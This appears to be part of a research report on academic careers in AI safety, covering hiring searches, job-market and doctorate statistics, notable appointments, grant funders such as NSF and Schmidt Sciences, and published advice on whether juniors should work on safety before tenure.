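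Departments often prefer open searches because, with the same numbers, one that considered only the 20 would miss the best applicant in 14 cases out of 15. This matters less if the department urgently needs someone to teach and supervise students in AI safety, or if the committee can't rank 300 people accurately. A committee with no safety researchers may underrate safety applicants in an open search, while a department that has decided to hire a safety researcher is more likely to ask for outside advice.

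Abraham Loeb, a Harvard astronomer, raised a different objection to the university's AI searches. He thinks it would be difficult to base long-term appointments on a technology that is changing so fast, and suggests waiting a few years. This is a fair criticism of a post for one technique, such as finding concepts inside today's language models, but a weaker one of a post in AI safety as a whole, because people will probably need to test and oversee AI systems for as long as they use them. Waiting would also delay the training of new researchers, since a professor hired in 2030 might not graduate a first doctoral student until 2035.

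A designated post is also risky if the department loses interest in the subject before the tenure vote, as David Meltzer believes happened at Iowa State. An open search shows that colleagues preferred the candidate to people in fields they knew well. That may help the candidate's tenure case six years later, although no study seems to have compared tenure results for the two kinds of hire.

Whether a narrow search makes sense depends partly on how many people a department is hiring. Johns Hopkins's engineering school is adding 150 tenure-track professors, so it can reserve a few posts for particular subjects and still search widely. A department with a single vacancy has more to lose from a narrow search. It could keep the search broad but name interpretability, evaluations and control as areas of interest, and ask someone who works on them to help read the applications.

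## How do safety-focused candidates fare on the academic job market?

Candidates who work on AI safety probably face about the same poor odds as other AI candidates. American universities advertise roughly one tenure-track post in AI for every four or five new AI doctorates. The comparison with other AI candidates is an inference from the market as a whole, because the main surveys of computer science hiring group people into areas such as AI and security, and none tracks safety-focused candidates from application to offer.

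### How many posts are there?

Craig Wills, a computer scientist at Worcester Polytechnic Institute, has counted advertised tenure-track posts in computer science since the mid-2010s. His *Analysis of Current and Future Computer Science Needs via Advertised Faculty Searches* (2022) reports close to 1,000 posts at 437 institutions for jobs starting in 2023. A year later he found 865 posts at 423 institutions.

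For 2026, *AI and Tech Roles Dominating Faculty Searches in Higher Education*, from the recruitment site Academic Jobs, reports 588 posts at 311 institutions and attributes the count only to a comprehensive review of job postings. The count is probably Wills's, since it groups AI with data mining and machine learning, as he does, and also compares the total with 2024. No count for 2027 seems to have appeared yet.

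| Start year | All posts | AI, data mining and machine learning | Security |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | About 1,000 | 18% (about 180) | – |
| 2024 | 865 | 21% (about 182) | 18% (about 156) |
| 2026 | 588 | 29% (about 171) | 21% (about 123) |

The surge in AI posts that Academic Jobs describes was in their share of posts. Between 2024 and 2026, the number of AI posts fell slightly, while departments cut posts outside AI by about 39%.

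Some departments also withdrew posts they had advertised. A professor at the University of Chicago called 2024–25 one of the most challenging years in recent history, when many top departments froze hiring or changed their priorities mid-season. A change of priorities is especially hard on candidates in a small specialty, who may have applied to only a few departments that wanted it.

Hiring may not recover soon, because departments justify new posts partly by student numbers. According to the Computing Research Association's *Taulbee Survey 2025*, new enrolments in computer science bachelor's degrees fell by 12.9% in 2025, and total enrolment in master's degrees fell by roughly 26%, which also reduces departments' income. Departments still expect to have 11.5% more assistant professors next year. That looks optimistic, because in departments that reported every year from 2020, the Computing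 Research Association found 6.6% fewer assistant professors in 2025 than in 2024, and the other two tenure-track ranks also shrank.

Demand for AI teaching has held up better. The *AI Index Report 2026*, an annual compilation of statistics from Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI, shows 17% more master's graduates in AI-related software fields in 2024 than in 2023. A safety candidate who can teach the standard machine learning course therefore has something to offer even a department that doesn't care about safety.

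### How many AI posts per new AI doctorate?

An estimate requires the number of AI doctorates awarded each year. The Computing Research Association's *Doctoral Programs* counts 2,198 computing doctorates from 109 American and Canadian departments and schools in 2025. Inside Higher Ed reports that 28% of computing doctorates in 2022–23 were in AI or machine learning. On average, 73% of American institutions respond to the association's survey, according to the National Academies' *Pathways to Doctoral Degrees in Computing* (2025).

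| Quantity | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| AI posts advertised for 2026 | 29% of 588 | 171 |
| New AI doctorates in departments that responded | 28% of 2,198 | 615 |
| New AI doctorates in all departments | 615 ÷ 0.73 | 843 |
| Posts per doctorate | 171 ÷ 615 or 171 ÷ 843 | 0.28 or 0.20 |

The lower ratio assumes that departments that didn't respond are as large as those that did. The non-responding departments are probably smaller, so the true ratio should lie between the two. Both ratios also assume that AI's share of doctorates hasn't changed since 2022–23. If it has risen to 35%, the ratios fall to 0.22 and 0.16.

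The table's count of 615 doctorates is close to an independent estimate of about 640. Stanford HAI's percentages for 2024 imply about 460 new AI doctorates, but that figure seems to leave out graduates whose jobs are unknown. In the 2025 survey, departments didn't know what had happened to 28% of their American graduates. If the same share is missing from Stanford's figure, the full total is about 640.

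The ratio of posts to doctorates overstates new graduates' chances, however. Departments fill about three-quarters of their posts, or around 130 of the 171. About a third of new assistant professors move from professorships at other schools, so perhaps 86 of the filled posts would go to first-time professors. That is equal to between 10% and 14% of a year's AI doctorates.

Most people with new AI doctorates go into industry, and only about 32% go into academia. If people from that 32% eventually filled all 86 posts, between a third and a little under half of them would become professors. Their real chances are probably lower, because people with foreign doctorates and people returning from industry also apply. Posts in Europe and Canada, and American searches open to every area, improve their chances somewhat.

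Open searches matter because departments often hire AI researchers without advertising for them. Wills surveyed 148 institutions for *Outcomes of Advertised Computer Science Faculty Searches for 2022*. They had tried to fill 379 posts and filled 289. AI accounted for 26% of the hires, exceeding its share of advertised posts by more than any other area did.

### Why security may be easier

Security has far more posts per new doctorate than AI. Wills found that security made up 19% of the posts that institutions sought to fill in 2022, but only 6% of new doctorates. If that 6% still holds, about 132 of the 2,198 doctorates in 2025 were in security, compared with about 123 security posts for 2026. This gives 0.93 posts per doctorate, more than three times the ratio for AI calculated the same way.

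Departments had trouble filling security posts in 2022, when security made up only 15% of hires. A safety researcher who studies jailbreaks, model theft or malicious instructions hidden in web pages could apply for many of these posts. However, a security hiring committee will look for papers at USENIX Security and may discount a candidate who has published only at NeurIPS.

Security posts have drawbacks for someone who wants to build a research group. In the 2024 advertisements, security was the most sought-after area at institutions whose highest computing degree is a bachelor's or master's, where professors have no doctoral students and usually teach more. At public universities that award doctorates, security came second to AI. A department hiring in security may also want someone to teach network security or cryptography, which a specialist in language models might not know well.

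### Who gets the jobs?

In 2025 departments filled 78% of their open assistant professorships, but only 26 of 46 associate professorships (57%) and 31 of 43 full professorships (72%). The Computing Research Association also collected 98 explanations for unfilled posts of all kinds. Candidates had turned down offers in 45 cases, and the department had found no one who met its goals in only 21.

A department may wait weeks for its first choice to decide, and by then its second choice has often accepted a job elsewhere, so a post can stay empty even though several applicants were good enough. Safety candidates who come second somewhere can improve their chances by telling the department chair that they are still interested and when their other offers expire.

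Hiring searches fail more often at institutions that don't award doctorates. In Wills's 2022 survey, only a few percent of universities that award doctorates hired nobody, compared with 29% of those that stop at master's degrees and 37% of bachelor's colleges. Less famous institutions may therefore have more unfilled posts than applicants assume, though few would suit someone whose research needs a large computing budget.

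Recent postdocs were the largest source of new assistant professors in 2025, making up 82 (38%) of the 218 for whom departments reported a previous job. Another 74 (34%) came from other schools, and only 17% came straight from a doctorate. In Wills's 2022 survey, 31% of new tenure-track faculty had just finished a doctorate and 23% came from a postdoc or research post. Wills included colleges and senior hires, while the 2025 figures cover only assistant professors in departments that award doctorates, so comparing the two may exaggerate the change.

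In a two-year postdoc, a safety researcher can turn a promising line of work into several papers, and the first of them has time to collect citations. Working with a well-known machine learning professor also gives the researcher a letter from someone the hiring committee will recognise, which is useful if their advisor is known mainly within AI safety. But many safety postdocs, like the one at Oxford, last only a year. Someone who starts a one-year job in September has to apply for professorships by December, before the new work has produced anything.

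### Recent appointments

Departments hire people whose main work is on safety, evaluation or AI governance. One of the latest is Sayash Kapoor, who will join the School of Information at UC Berkeley in 2027. Kapoor studies how to evaluate AI agents and writes on AI policy, often with the Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan. Both are sceptical of predictions that AI will suddenly escape human control. Kapoor's appointment is good evidence that a university will hire someone for work on evaluations, but weaker evidence about how it would treat a candidate who expects AI to cause a catastrophe.

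Other appointments since 2019 span several kinds of department.

| Person | Main subject | University and department | Rank when hired |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jacob Steinhardt | Robustness and understanding of machine learning models | UC Berkeley, statistics | Assistant professor |
| Dylan Hadfield-Menell | Alignment | MIT, electrical engineering and computer science | Assistant professor |
| David Krueger | Alignment and risks from advanced AI | University of Cambridge, engineering; later University of Montreal, computer science | Assistant professor |
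| Peter Henderson | AI law, policy and safety | Princeton University, computer science and public affairs | Assistant professor |
| Atoosa Kasirzadeh | Ethics and governance of AI | Carnegie Mellon University, philosophy and software and societal systems | Assistant professor |
| Gillian Hadfield | Alignment and governance | Johns Hopkins University, government and policy and computer science | Full professor |

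The three researchers who work on governance or ethics all have ties to two departments or schools, while the three technical researchers each joined one. This fits the earlier evidence that scholars who cross disciplines do best at universities that want their combination of fields. Hadfield was already an established professor of law and economics, so her move is weak evidence of a new graduate's prospects.

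These seven people are a selection, and even a complete list would not give a success rate without the number of people who tried. Seven appointments would be a 35% success rate if 20 safety researchers had looked for such jobs over the same years, and 3.5% if 200 had. Nobody publishes the names of unsuccessful applicants, and someone who fails to get a professorship and joins an AI company has much the same CV as someone who never applied.

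A list of appointments is also biased towards famous universities, because a new professor at MIT gets more attention than one at a regional university. It can include people who took up safety only after they were hired, or even after tenure. Krueger appears once in the table but accounts for two appointments, so the number of appointments differs from the number of people.

A complete list would still be useful with a baseline for comparison. Safety papers made up 8.3% of the papers at the main machine learning conferences in 2026. If safety researchers made up the same share of new AI doctorates, about 50 would graduate each year in the United States and Canada. If they did as well as everyone else on the job market, they would take about 11 of the roughly 130 AI posts that departments fill each year. A careful count that found only two or three would suggest that safety candidates either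 do worse or apply less often. However, their share of papers is a rough substitute for their share of people, and recent graduates began their doctorates when the field was much smaller.

### Does company pay change who applies?

Industry pay probably affects who applies for academic jobs, but the available figures cover the jobs graduates took, not the ones they wanted. In 2025, of the new computing PhDs from American universities whose jobs were known, 61.7% went into industry and 32.2% into academia, including postdocs and teaching posts.

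Academic Jobs reports that technology companies offer AI researchers twice the average academic salary, and that AI professors earn 20–30% more than other computer scientists, but it gives no data for either claim. The information school at the University of Washington offers a new professor about $125,000 for nine months. If a company would pay twice that, someone who took the university job would give up about $750,000 over a six-year probation, not counting summer pay or company shares. The leading AI companies often pay far more than double.

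The number of new AI PhDs entering academia rose from 79 in 2022 to 145 in 2024, according to Stanford HAI, even though companies were competing hard for them. The number entering industry barely changed, from 280 to 288, and industry's share of those entering industry, academia or government fell from 77% to 65%. Companies may pay a few people very well without having many jobs for new graduates, and several large technology companies cut staff in 2022 and 2023.

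The balance has since moved back toward industry, at least for computing as a whole. In departments that reported every year, academia's share of new PhD graduates fell from 40.1% in 2024 to 33.1% in 2025, while industry's rose from 54.8% to 61.4%. Universities were freezing posts at the time, so the supply of academic jobs may have mattered as much as pay.

Safety researchers have further reasons to choose a company. The largest AI developers have their own safety teams, whose members can study unreleased models with far more computing power than a university can afford. Government institutes and non-profits also hire people to evaluate models. Someone who expects dangerous AI within a few years may not want to spend six years working towards tenure. But some people will accept lower pay to be a professor, because professors can criticise a company more freely than its employees can, and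 can train students who go on to work in many places.

If industry attracts enough safety researchers, a department could end up with none without ever having rejected one. Suppose 20 safety researchers finish a doctorate in the same year, and the 10 with the best records join companies. A hiring committee would see only the other 10 and might conclude that the field is weak. But those 10 might do better than if all 20 had applied, because departments that want a safety researcher would have fewer to choose from.

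Few professors leave for non-academic jobs, which accounted for only 20 of the 267 departures (7.5%) that departments reported in 2025. This figure understates how much time professors spend at companies, because those on leave usually remain on the faculty. Samuel Bowman, for example, went on leave from New York University to work on safety at Anthropic. A department that has lost a safety researcher this way may ask the next candidate, directly or indirectly, how long they intend to stay.

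### A study that would settle the question

A good study would start with people who are about to apply and count those who don't get jobs. The American Political Science Association (APSA) already does something similar by asking departments about all their doctoral students on the job market, which lets it calculate a placement rate. APSA's *Students on the Job Market* covers 181 students from 31 institutions in 2024–25. The placement rate was lower than in previous years, which is bad news for governance scholars who hope for a job in political science.

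For AI safety, researchers could ask doctoral students and postdocs in machine learning each September, before applications are due, whether they plan to apply for professorships. They would decide at that point who counts as a safety researcher, based on each person's existing papers and a definition fixed in advance. If they decided later, someone who joined a company's safety team in June might count as a safety researcher only because of that job.

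The comparison group should be people in other areas of machine learning who apply in the same year. Ideally, researchers would match each safety candidate with several people from the same department, or even people who had the same advisor, since a famous advisor helps in any field. They would also need to account for how long candidates had been postdocs, how many places they applied to, whether they needed a visa, and whether a partner's job limited where they could live.

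Papers and citations are harder to adjust for because a candidate's topic can affect them. It makes sense to compare candidates with similar records, since they should have equal chances if departments are indifferent to the topic. But a student in agent foundations might have two papers instead of six because the work is poorly suited to conferences, and matching on papers would hide that disadvantage. The study should therefore report results with and without the adjustment for papers and citations. The result without it would show the overall effect of choosing safety, if the earlier adjustments are good enough. The result with it would be closer to how departments treat the topic itself.

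Researchers studying this question should record interviews and offers as well as the job each person took. Otherwise, a candidate who turned down three professorships to join Anthropic would be counted as having failed to get one. If safety candidates got as many offers as other candidates but accepted fewer, the likely cause would be company pay or some other preference. If they got fewer interviews than other candidates with similar records, the more likely cause would be how departments choose whom to interview.

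The main difficulty is the small number of candidates. To have an 80% chance of detecting a real difference at the usual 5% significance level, a study needs roughly

$$n \approx \left(1+\frac{1}{k}\right)\frac{7.84\,p(1-p)}{d^2}$$

safety candidates. Here *k* is the number of comparison candidates for each safety candidate, *p* is the average success rate, and *d* is the difference in success rates. If 30% of other candidates and 20% of safety candidates got an offer, a study with three comparison candidates for each safety candidate would need about 200 safety candidates. With 50 new safety doctors a year, of whom about a third stay in academia, that would take 12 years. If only 10% of safety candidates got an offer, about 42 would be enough, and the study could finish in three years.

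Researchers could learn more from each candidate by studying individual applications. A candidate may send the same CV to 40 departments, so differences in how those departments respond can't come from differences in the candidate's record. Researchers could compare departments that already have a safety researcher with departments that don't, and use candidates from other areas to check whether the first group interviews more people in general. At 40 applications each, 16 safety candidates a year would submit about 640. These would not be independent observations, because a strong candidate does well in many places, but researchers might still learn within a year or two whether having a colleague in the field makes a department more willing to interview safety candidates.

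## Do grants for safety research help at hiring and tenure?

Grants for safety research probably help at tenure, but a foundation grant or company gift probably counts for somewhat less than a federal grant of the same size. Nobody seems to have compared tenure results by source of funding, so this is an inference from what each kind of money does for a department. Grants matter less at hiring, because few people who have just finished a doctorate or postdoc have led one. Hiring committees guess whether a candidate can raise money later.

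### Why departments care about grants

Machine learning professors spend grant money mainly on doctoral students. Start-up money from the university typically runs out after a few years, and a professor without grants can then take on few students unless the students support themselves by teaching. A professor with fewer students usually publishes fewer papers, so a lack of funding can hurt a tenure case even if funding is not among the department's criteria.

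A grant can also be evidence of quality. The National Science Foundation (NSF), the main federal funder of academic computer science in the United States, has outside researchers review proposals and rejects most proposals. A chemist on the college committee may not be able to judge an interpretability project, but can see that specialists chose it over others.

Universities also want the overhead, an additional charge for buildings, administration and other shared costs. Each American research university negotiates a rate with the federal government, often between 50% and 60% of the direct costs of the research. If a grant totals *G* and the rate is *r*, the university receives

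$$\text{overhead} = G\times\frac{r}{1+r}$$

At an overhead rate of 60%, a federal grant of $1 million provides $625,000 for research and $375,000 for overhead. Schmidt Sciences, a foundation created by the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and his wife Wendy, pays overhead of at most 10%. At that maximum, a $1 million grant would provide about $909,000 for research and $91,000 for overhead. The professor would therefore have about $284,000 more for research than with the federal grant, all of it money that would otherwise go to the university as overhead.

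The real difference is usually smaller, because federal overhead doesn't apply to some costs, such as tuition and expensive equipment. It could also shrink if the government cut its overhead rates. The Trump administration tried to cap them at 15% in 2025, but courts blocked the cap. Under it, the federal grant would bring the university only about $130,000 in overhead.

A professor may therefore prefer the foundation's money while the dean prefers the government's, which comes with more overhead. The professor's students and papers count toward tenure whoever paid for them, so the lower overhead is unlikely to stop a strong candidate. Overhead matters more when a department decides which research area to expand.

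### Federal grants

NSF has no current programme specifically for AI safety, but safety researchers can apply to its general ones. The largest for computing is *Future Computing Research (Future CoRe)* (2025), which offers up to $280 million a year for as many as 600 projects. Most projects get $150,000 to $250,000 a year for three or four years. Of its 11 branches, Robust Intelligence is probably the best fit for technical safety research and Human-Centered Computing for sociotechnical research. People who study attacks on AI systems can also apply to NSF's *Security, Privacy, and Trust in Cyberspace (SaTC 2.0)*.

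For an assistant professor, the most useful federal grant is probably NSF's CAREER award, which is only for people without tenure. The minimum award is $400,000 or $500,000 over five years, depending on the field, according to the University of Utah's *NSF Faculty Early Career Development (CAREER) Program*. In computing, the minimum is $400,000, or $80,000 a year, which might pay for one doctoral student. The award's prestige matters more than the money, because professors in other sciences know the award and know it is hard to win.

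Applicants need a tenure-track post or its equivalent and can't share the award with a co-investigator. NSF (2026) reminded applicants in April that they also need a letter from their department chair. Stanford University tells its faculty they can enter at most three of the annual competitions, which close in July. Someone who starts work in autumn 2026 could apply in 2027, 2028 and 2029 and know the last result before a tenure review in 2031 or 2032.

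NSF once had a safety programme, *Safe Learning-Enabled Systems* (2023), which offered $20 million over two years in partnership with Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures, two linked philanthropic organisations. Projects could receive up to $1.5 million. NSF reviewed the proposals and set no special limit on overhead, so professors could get donor-backed money for safety research in the form universities like best. The first awards totalled $10.9 million, and NSF has since archived the programme.

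The programme covered only part of AI safety. NSF required applicants to define safety precisely and explain how they would establish it, mathematically or experimentally. It excluded research on defending systems against attackers. Interpretability researchers could apply, but a proposal to develop a conceptual argument about future AI would not have qualified.

All federal grants have become harder to get. By mid-September 2026, NSF had made 6,200 grants in the fiscal year, compared with 8,600 at the same point a year earlier and more than 10,000 in each of the four years before that (Quinn, 2026, *NSF Over Billion Behind on Grants; IES Says Will Give Funds*). The Association of American Universities points out that the previous year's total was already the lowest since 1985. In computing, NSF had made 474 new grants by 19 August, compared with an average of 838 by that date in 2021–2024,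 according to *NSF's Biggest AI Funding Door Closes September 10* (2026), a blog post by Granted, which sells help with grant applications.

The American Institute of Physics (AIP, 2026) cites a *Nature* report that the White House is withholding $1 billion of NSF's budget for a programme of "Grand Research Challenges". NSF has also begun to pay most grants in full at the start instead of year by year, which leaves less money for new ones. That part of the decline may be temporary, since NSF will owe nothing in later years on grants it has already paid in full.

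Governance scholars have lost the most. By late August, NSF's social sciences directorate had made only 84 new grants, about 11% of its usual number, and none in political science, sociology or economics (Wen, 2026, *New NSF grants fall to a 40-year low*, a Chinese summary of *Nature*'s reporting). Most of the 84 went to subjects such as AI, cognitive neuroscience and decision-making, so a proposal about how people make decisions with AI might still have a chance.

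NSF grantmaking may partly recover in 2027. In August, NSF announced 12 funding calls worth more than $1.5 billion. *NSF Leadership in a New Golden Age of Science* (Stone, 2026) promises more awards lasting five years or longer. NSF also plans to try "golden tickets", which let one reviewer champion a proposal that the rest of the panel would reject. This could help research that computer scientists disagree about, such as agent foundations.

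### Foundations, the British government and companies

Schmidt Sciences ran the largest recent call aimed at academics. Its programme is called "Science of Trustworthy AI", but the research agenda is mostly about safety in the narrow sense, including why models learn unintended goals and how people could oversee systems more capable than themselves. Foundation staff and outside reviewers judge the proposals together. They prefer collaborations between several laboratories, so an assistant professor may be the junior partner on someone else's grant.

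The foundation also ran a pilot on detecting deception inside models, described in *Request for Proposals, AI Interpretability (2026)*, and helped fund a call for proposals on the risks of many AI agents interacting. The call's other funders include Google DeepMind, Google's charitable arm and a British government research agency, according to the University at Albany's *Schmidt Sciences and Others*.

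In 2025, Open Philanthropy's *A Call for AI Safety Research* announced plans to spend about $40 million on technical research over five months. That call has ended, but the funder, renamed Coefficient Giving in late 2025, still had a technical team making grants in 2026. According to MATS's *Coefficient Giving — Technical AI Safety*, written for a fellowship programme, the team considers proposals it receives and also approaches researchers whose work it wants to fund. A professor could therefore get a large grant without entering a competition, but that grant would be harder to explain in a tenure dossier.

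The UK AI Security Institute is part of the government, but companies and philanthropists also contributed to its largest grant programme, *The Alignment Project*. The programme gave more than £27 million to over 60 projects, an average of roughly £450,000 each, and its partners include OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Schmidt Sciences. The institute also has a smaller Challenge Fund, described in its *Grants*. Applicants first send a short expression of interest. If it passes, they work on the full proposal with one of the institute's researchers. The process should take about ten weeks, which suits someone on probation. However, the institute normally pays monthly in arrears, so the university has to cover the costs first.

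| Programme | Amount per project | Who can apply | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| NSF, Future CoRe | Up to $1 million | American universities and non-profits | Target dates each September and February |
| NSF CAREER | At least $400,000 in computing | Untenured assistant professors in the United States | Deadline each July |
| Schmidt Sciences, trustworthy AI | Up to $1 million, or $1 million to $5 million and above | Researchers at universities, laboratories and non-profits worldwide | Closed in May 2026 |
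| Schmidt Sciences, interpretability | $300,000 to $1 million | Researchers and institutions worldwide | Closed in May 2026 |
| Cooperative AI Foundation and others, multi-agent safety | Up to $300,000, or $300,000 to $1 million | Researchers worldwide | Closed in August 2026 |
| Coefficient Giving, AI governance | Varies | People and organisations worldwide | Closed in January 2026 |
| UK AI Security Institute, Alignment Project | £50,000 to £1 million | Researchers in many disciplines | Closed, with no similar round likely in 2026 |
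| UK AI Security Institute, Challenge Fund | £50,000 to £200,000 | Universities and non-profits in Britain and abroad | Opened in March 2025 |

Companies also give money directly to professors, often as gifts, which usually come with little or no overhead and no formal list of results to deliver. A gift can be the easiest money to spend, since a professor can use it for a student whose project has changed. A sponsored research contract brings more overhead but often gives the company rights over inventions or time to review papers before publication. Instead of cash, some companies offer computing credits, which help with experiments but can't pay a student.

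### Does it matter who paid?

Few written criteria seem to rank funders, and nobody seems to have surveyed tenure committees on how they compare an NSF grant with one from a donor. Much therefore depends on how a department words its criteria. A department that asks only for "external funding" would have to count a grant from Coefficient Giving, but one that asks for "peer-reviewed" grants could exclude it if only the funder's staff had chosen it.

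Schmidt's grants should do better under the second wording, because outside reviewers help choose them. The Alignment Project has the backing of a government institute and an expert advisory board, so many committees would probably treat its grants much like public money. A company gift is the weakest evidence of quality, since the company may only have wanted a good relationship with the professor or a chance to recruit the students. But a gift that pays for two students still leads to papers, which the committee will judge separately.

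A department chair can help a safety grant count more like an NSF grant by explaining how the funder chose its projects. "Won $800,000 from Schmidt Sciences" means little to a historian on the university committee. If the chair's report adds that specialists reviewed the proposal and gives the share of proposals that were funded, the historian can compare the two kinds of grant. This doesn't work as well in a small field, where the same senior researcher may advise the funder and write one of the external letters. The committee could then count one person's good opinion twice.

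Federal grants will probably remain the standard for tenure for some time, because the people who vote on it mostly built their careers on them. But if NSF keeps making so few grants, many good assistant professors will reach their reviews without one. Committees would then have to lower their expectations or take other funders more seriously. Safety researchers would benefit, because they can apply for more philanthropic money than most computer scientists can.

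### Freedom from fashion, or a new pressure?

Philanthropic money can protect research that a professor's colleagues don't value. A department that thinks work on deceptive models is speculative may not fund a safety researcher's students, and an NSF panel of similar computer scientists may reject the researcher's proposal for the same reason. A foundation that cares about deception can pay for the students anyway. After five years, the department can judge the professor's results instead of the idea.

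Federal funding is also under pressure. The White House is already keeping part of NSF's budget from ordinary grants, and Garisto (2026) reports in *Top U.S. science funder slows research grants to universities* that NSF may be limiting grants to certain universities for unclear reasons. A professor who has both federal and non-federal funding is safer than one who relies on federal grants alone.

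The opposing argument is that a professor whose grant frees them from the department's preferences has to satisfy the donor's instead. Schmidt Sciences judges proposals partly by how well they fit its research agenda, and asks for a plausible argument that the work will reduce risks from the most advanced AI. Someone who suspects that those risks are exaggerated could still propose a careful test of them, but would have a harder time making that argument. Projects in Schmidt's joint call also can't include lobbying or other efforts to influence legislation, which further restricts governance scholars.

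There are also few donors. Schmidt Sciences appears in four of the eight programmes in the table, so a professor whose approach its staff dislike would lose access to much of the available money. Computer science departments are more numerous and disagree with one another more, so a researcher whom one department rejects can apply to 40 others.

Donors can also change their priorities before an assistant professor comes up for tenure. Coefficient Giving stopped taking applications for its *Request for Proposals* on AI for forecasting and reasoning on 7 February 2026. Less than three weeks later, it told applicants that it was winding down its Forecasting Fund and expected to support fewer projects than it had announced. An assistant professor with a laboratory built around that subject would have had to find another funder quickly or change topic. A grant of one to three years doesn't protect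 against this the way an endowed chair does.

Company money raises a more direct conflict of interest, because a safety researcher may be testing the sponsor's own products. Drug trials sponsored by the manufacturer favour its drug more often than other trials do. Nobody seems to have made the same comparison for AI safety. A company could also shape research without interfering with results, by funding people who study problems it finds convenient, such as jailbreaks, and not those who study whether it should release a model.

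Funders can limit this influence by giving up control over who gets the money. In the Safe Learning-Enabled Systems programme, employees of the two philanthropic partners could not take part in proposals, even by writing a letter of support. Pooling money from several funders also helps, because a professor who criticises one of the Alignment Project's many partners doesn't depend on that partner alone. Donors can still influence which subjects get money under either arrangement.

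Despite these problems, philanthropic money seems worth taking for an assistant professor, as long as it doesn't pay for everything. If one foundation supports two of a professor's five students and then stops, the professor can probably cover them until the next grant arrives, but if it was supporting four, the lab may have to close a year before the tenure vote.

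## What do advisors tell juniors who want to work on safety?

Most published advice encourages juniors to start on AI safety early, preferably on topics that other machine learning researchers also value. Some advisors would prefer that juniors leave academia for a company, or never enter it. Hardly anyone recommends in print that juniors build a conventional record first and turn to safety after tenure, although people have argued at length about whether useful work is possible before tenure.

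The advice is mostly opinion based on personal experience, and nobody seems to have checked whether people who followed it did better. Much of it is about whether to do a doctorate, because the forums where it appears have more students than professors.

### Starting on safety now

David Krueger explained in *AI x-risk reduction* (2021) why he had chosen a tenure-track job at Cambridge over one in industry. He accepted that companies offer more resources and fewer duties outside research, and that employees might influence how their company develops and releases advanced AI. He thought these were good reasons to choose industry, but "far from definitive". In the discussion below the post, he agreed that academia was clearly better over a horizon of 5–10 years for someone starting a professorship, or 10–15 years for someone starting a doctorate.

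Krueger has worked openly on AI risk throughout. According to *David Krueger on AI alignment in academia and coordination*, an interview from January 2023, he had seven doctoral students and let them direct their own research. He later moved to Montreal, and in 2025 the Canadian research organisation CIFAR made him one of its AI chairs. So an academic can build a safety group before getting tenure, but people who tried and failed have less reason to publish advice.

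Other advisors suggest safety topics that also count as mainstream machine learning. *AI safety technical research*, a guide from the career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, points out that much useful academic work doesn't carry a safety label. Its examples include interpretability and research on backdoors, which are hidden triggers that change a model's behaviour. A candidate can accurately present such work to a hiring committee as a contribution to machine learning and to safety researchers as a way of reducing risk.

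Togelius and Yannakakis, two tenured professors who study AI in video games, gave similar advice in *Choose Your Weapon* (2023), though the paper is not about safety. It lists ways for academics to stay relevant when companies have far more computing power. One is to analyse public models, either by working out which mechanisms they have learned or by finding ways to break them. Safety researchers would call this interpretability and red-teaming. Another is to work on a problem that almost nobody else considers important, as both professors did early in their careers, but they warn that papers on niche topics are harder to publish at the main AI conferences.

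Lewis Hammond, a doctoral student at the time, combined the open and mainstream approaches in *How to do a PhD in AI safety*. Hammond recommends a personal research agenda that explains how the work would reduce the risk of catastrophe, and a mix of ambitious and achievable projects. For people who want academic jobs, a few excellent papers in respected venues are better than many ordinary ones, because the job talk and interviews will probably matter more than the CV.

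Hammond also describes working on other people's priorities as a kind of trade. A researcher who contributes to a problem the field cares about may find others in the field more willing to listen later. The danger is that after several years the researcher adopts the field's priorities and never returns to the original question.

*More people getting into AI safety should do a PhD* (Gleave, Ortega and McGowan, 2024) suggests that new doctoral students can start with other people's ideas, including projects unrelated to safety, to learn how to run experiments and write papers. Meanwhile they keep a list of safety ideas, and after a year or two they start working on the best of them. The post mainly reflects the views of Adam Gleave, who co-founded the research non-profit FAR.AI after a doctorate at Berkeley. Some commenters on the post think students should work on safety from the start of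 the doctorate, and one advises people motivated by catastrophic risk against any doctorate that doesn't contribute directly to alignment.

### The argument about waiting for tenure

The fullest debate about tenure took place in 2021 under a forum post called *How to PhD*. Its pseudonymous author, eca, was an MIT graduate student who worked on catastrophic biological risks and whose experience was mostly in synthetic biology. Eca warned that academic incentives "will poison your brain" and was unenthusiastic about young people concerned with such risks becoming professors.

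In the comments, eca argued that researchers get almost nothing directly useful done before tenure. That would make academia a gamble lasting 10 to 15 years, through a doctorate, one or more postdocs and about five years as a junior professor. In eca's view, luck plays a large part. For every person from a top Harvard or MIT laboratory who became a professor, eca knew of perhaps five at least as talented who did not, and the difference was often whether a risky project had happened to work.

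eca valued an hour of work now at about two hours of work 15 years later. If the value of time falls steadily at that rate, the second half of a 30-year career is worth half as much as the first. Someone who did nothing useful until getting tenure in year 15 would lose two-thirds of the career's value, even if tenure were guaranteed. If half of their work before tenure were useful, they would lose one-third. The case against academia therefore depends heavily on how much useful work a person can do before tenure.

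A commenter replied that in computer science the hard part is getting hired, and that the vast majority of tenure-track professors at top universities get tenure. (The evidence on tenure above suggests this is roughly right for people who reach a vote but too optimistic for new hires.) The commenter guessed that the rate was about 80%, so a typical assistant professor could spend some time on less popular topics, but probably not on something that nobody in the department or elsewhere cared about. The commenter also said that teaching and administration were bigger obstacles than publishing, and that tenure doesn't remove them.

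In response, eca accepted that tenure might be easier to get in computer science, perhaps because companies compete for the same people, but asked for an example of a recently hired computer scientist who had received tenure even though their research was poorly received. The commenter didn't name one. Another participant pointed out that a professor who strays too far from what colleagues value could be one of the few who are denied tenure.

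The two sides agreed that an assistant professor can't ignore colleagues' opinions. They disagreed about how different useful research is from the work those colleagues reward. For technical AI safety, the difference is probably much smaller now than in 2021, because the main machine learning conferences publish far more safety research. Biologists may still face the problem that eca described.

Gleave, then a fourth-year doctoral student, advised deciding what to work on first, and then finding an employer whose incentives happen to fit. Gleave disagreed that academia has unusually bad incentives, and described a finance firm Gleave knew of where pay depended on each group's profit divided by the risk of its own strategies. Groups swapped strategies so that each looked less risky and earned more, while the firm's total risk stayed the same. *Advice for current potential PhD students* agrees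 with Gleave, because the academics its author had worked with didn't respond strongly to incentives.

None of these people told juniors to wait until tenure. Togelius and Yannakakis come closest, saying that it is easier to be a rebel at the start of a career or after tenure, when there is less to lose. This implies that the tenure-track years are the worst time to take risks, but it is also a reason to take risks as a student.

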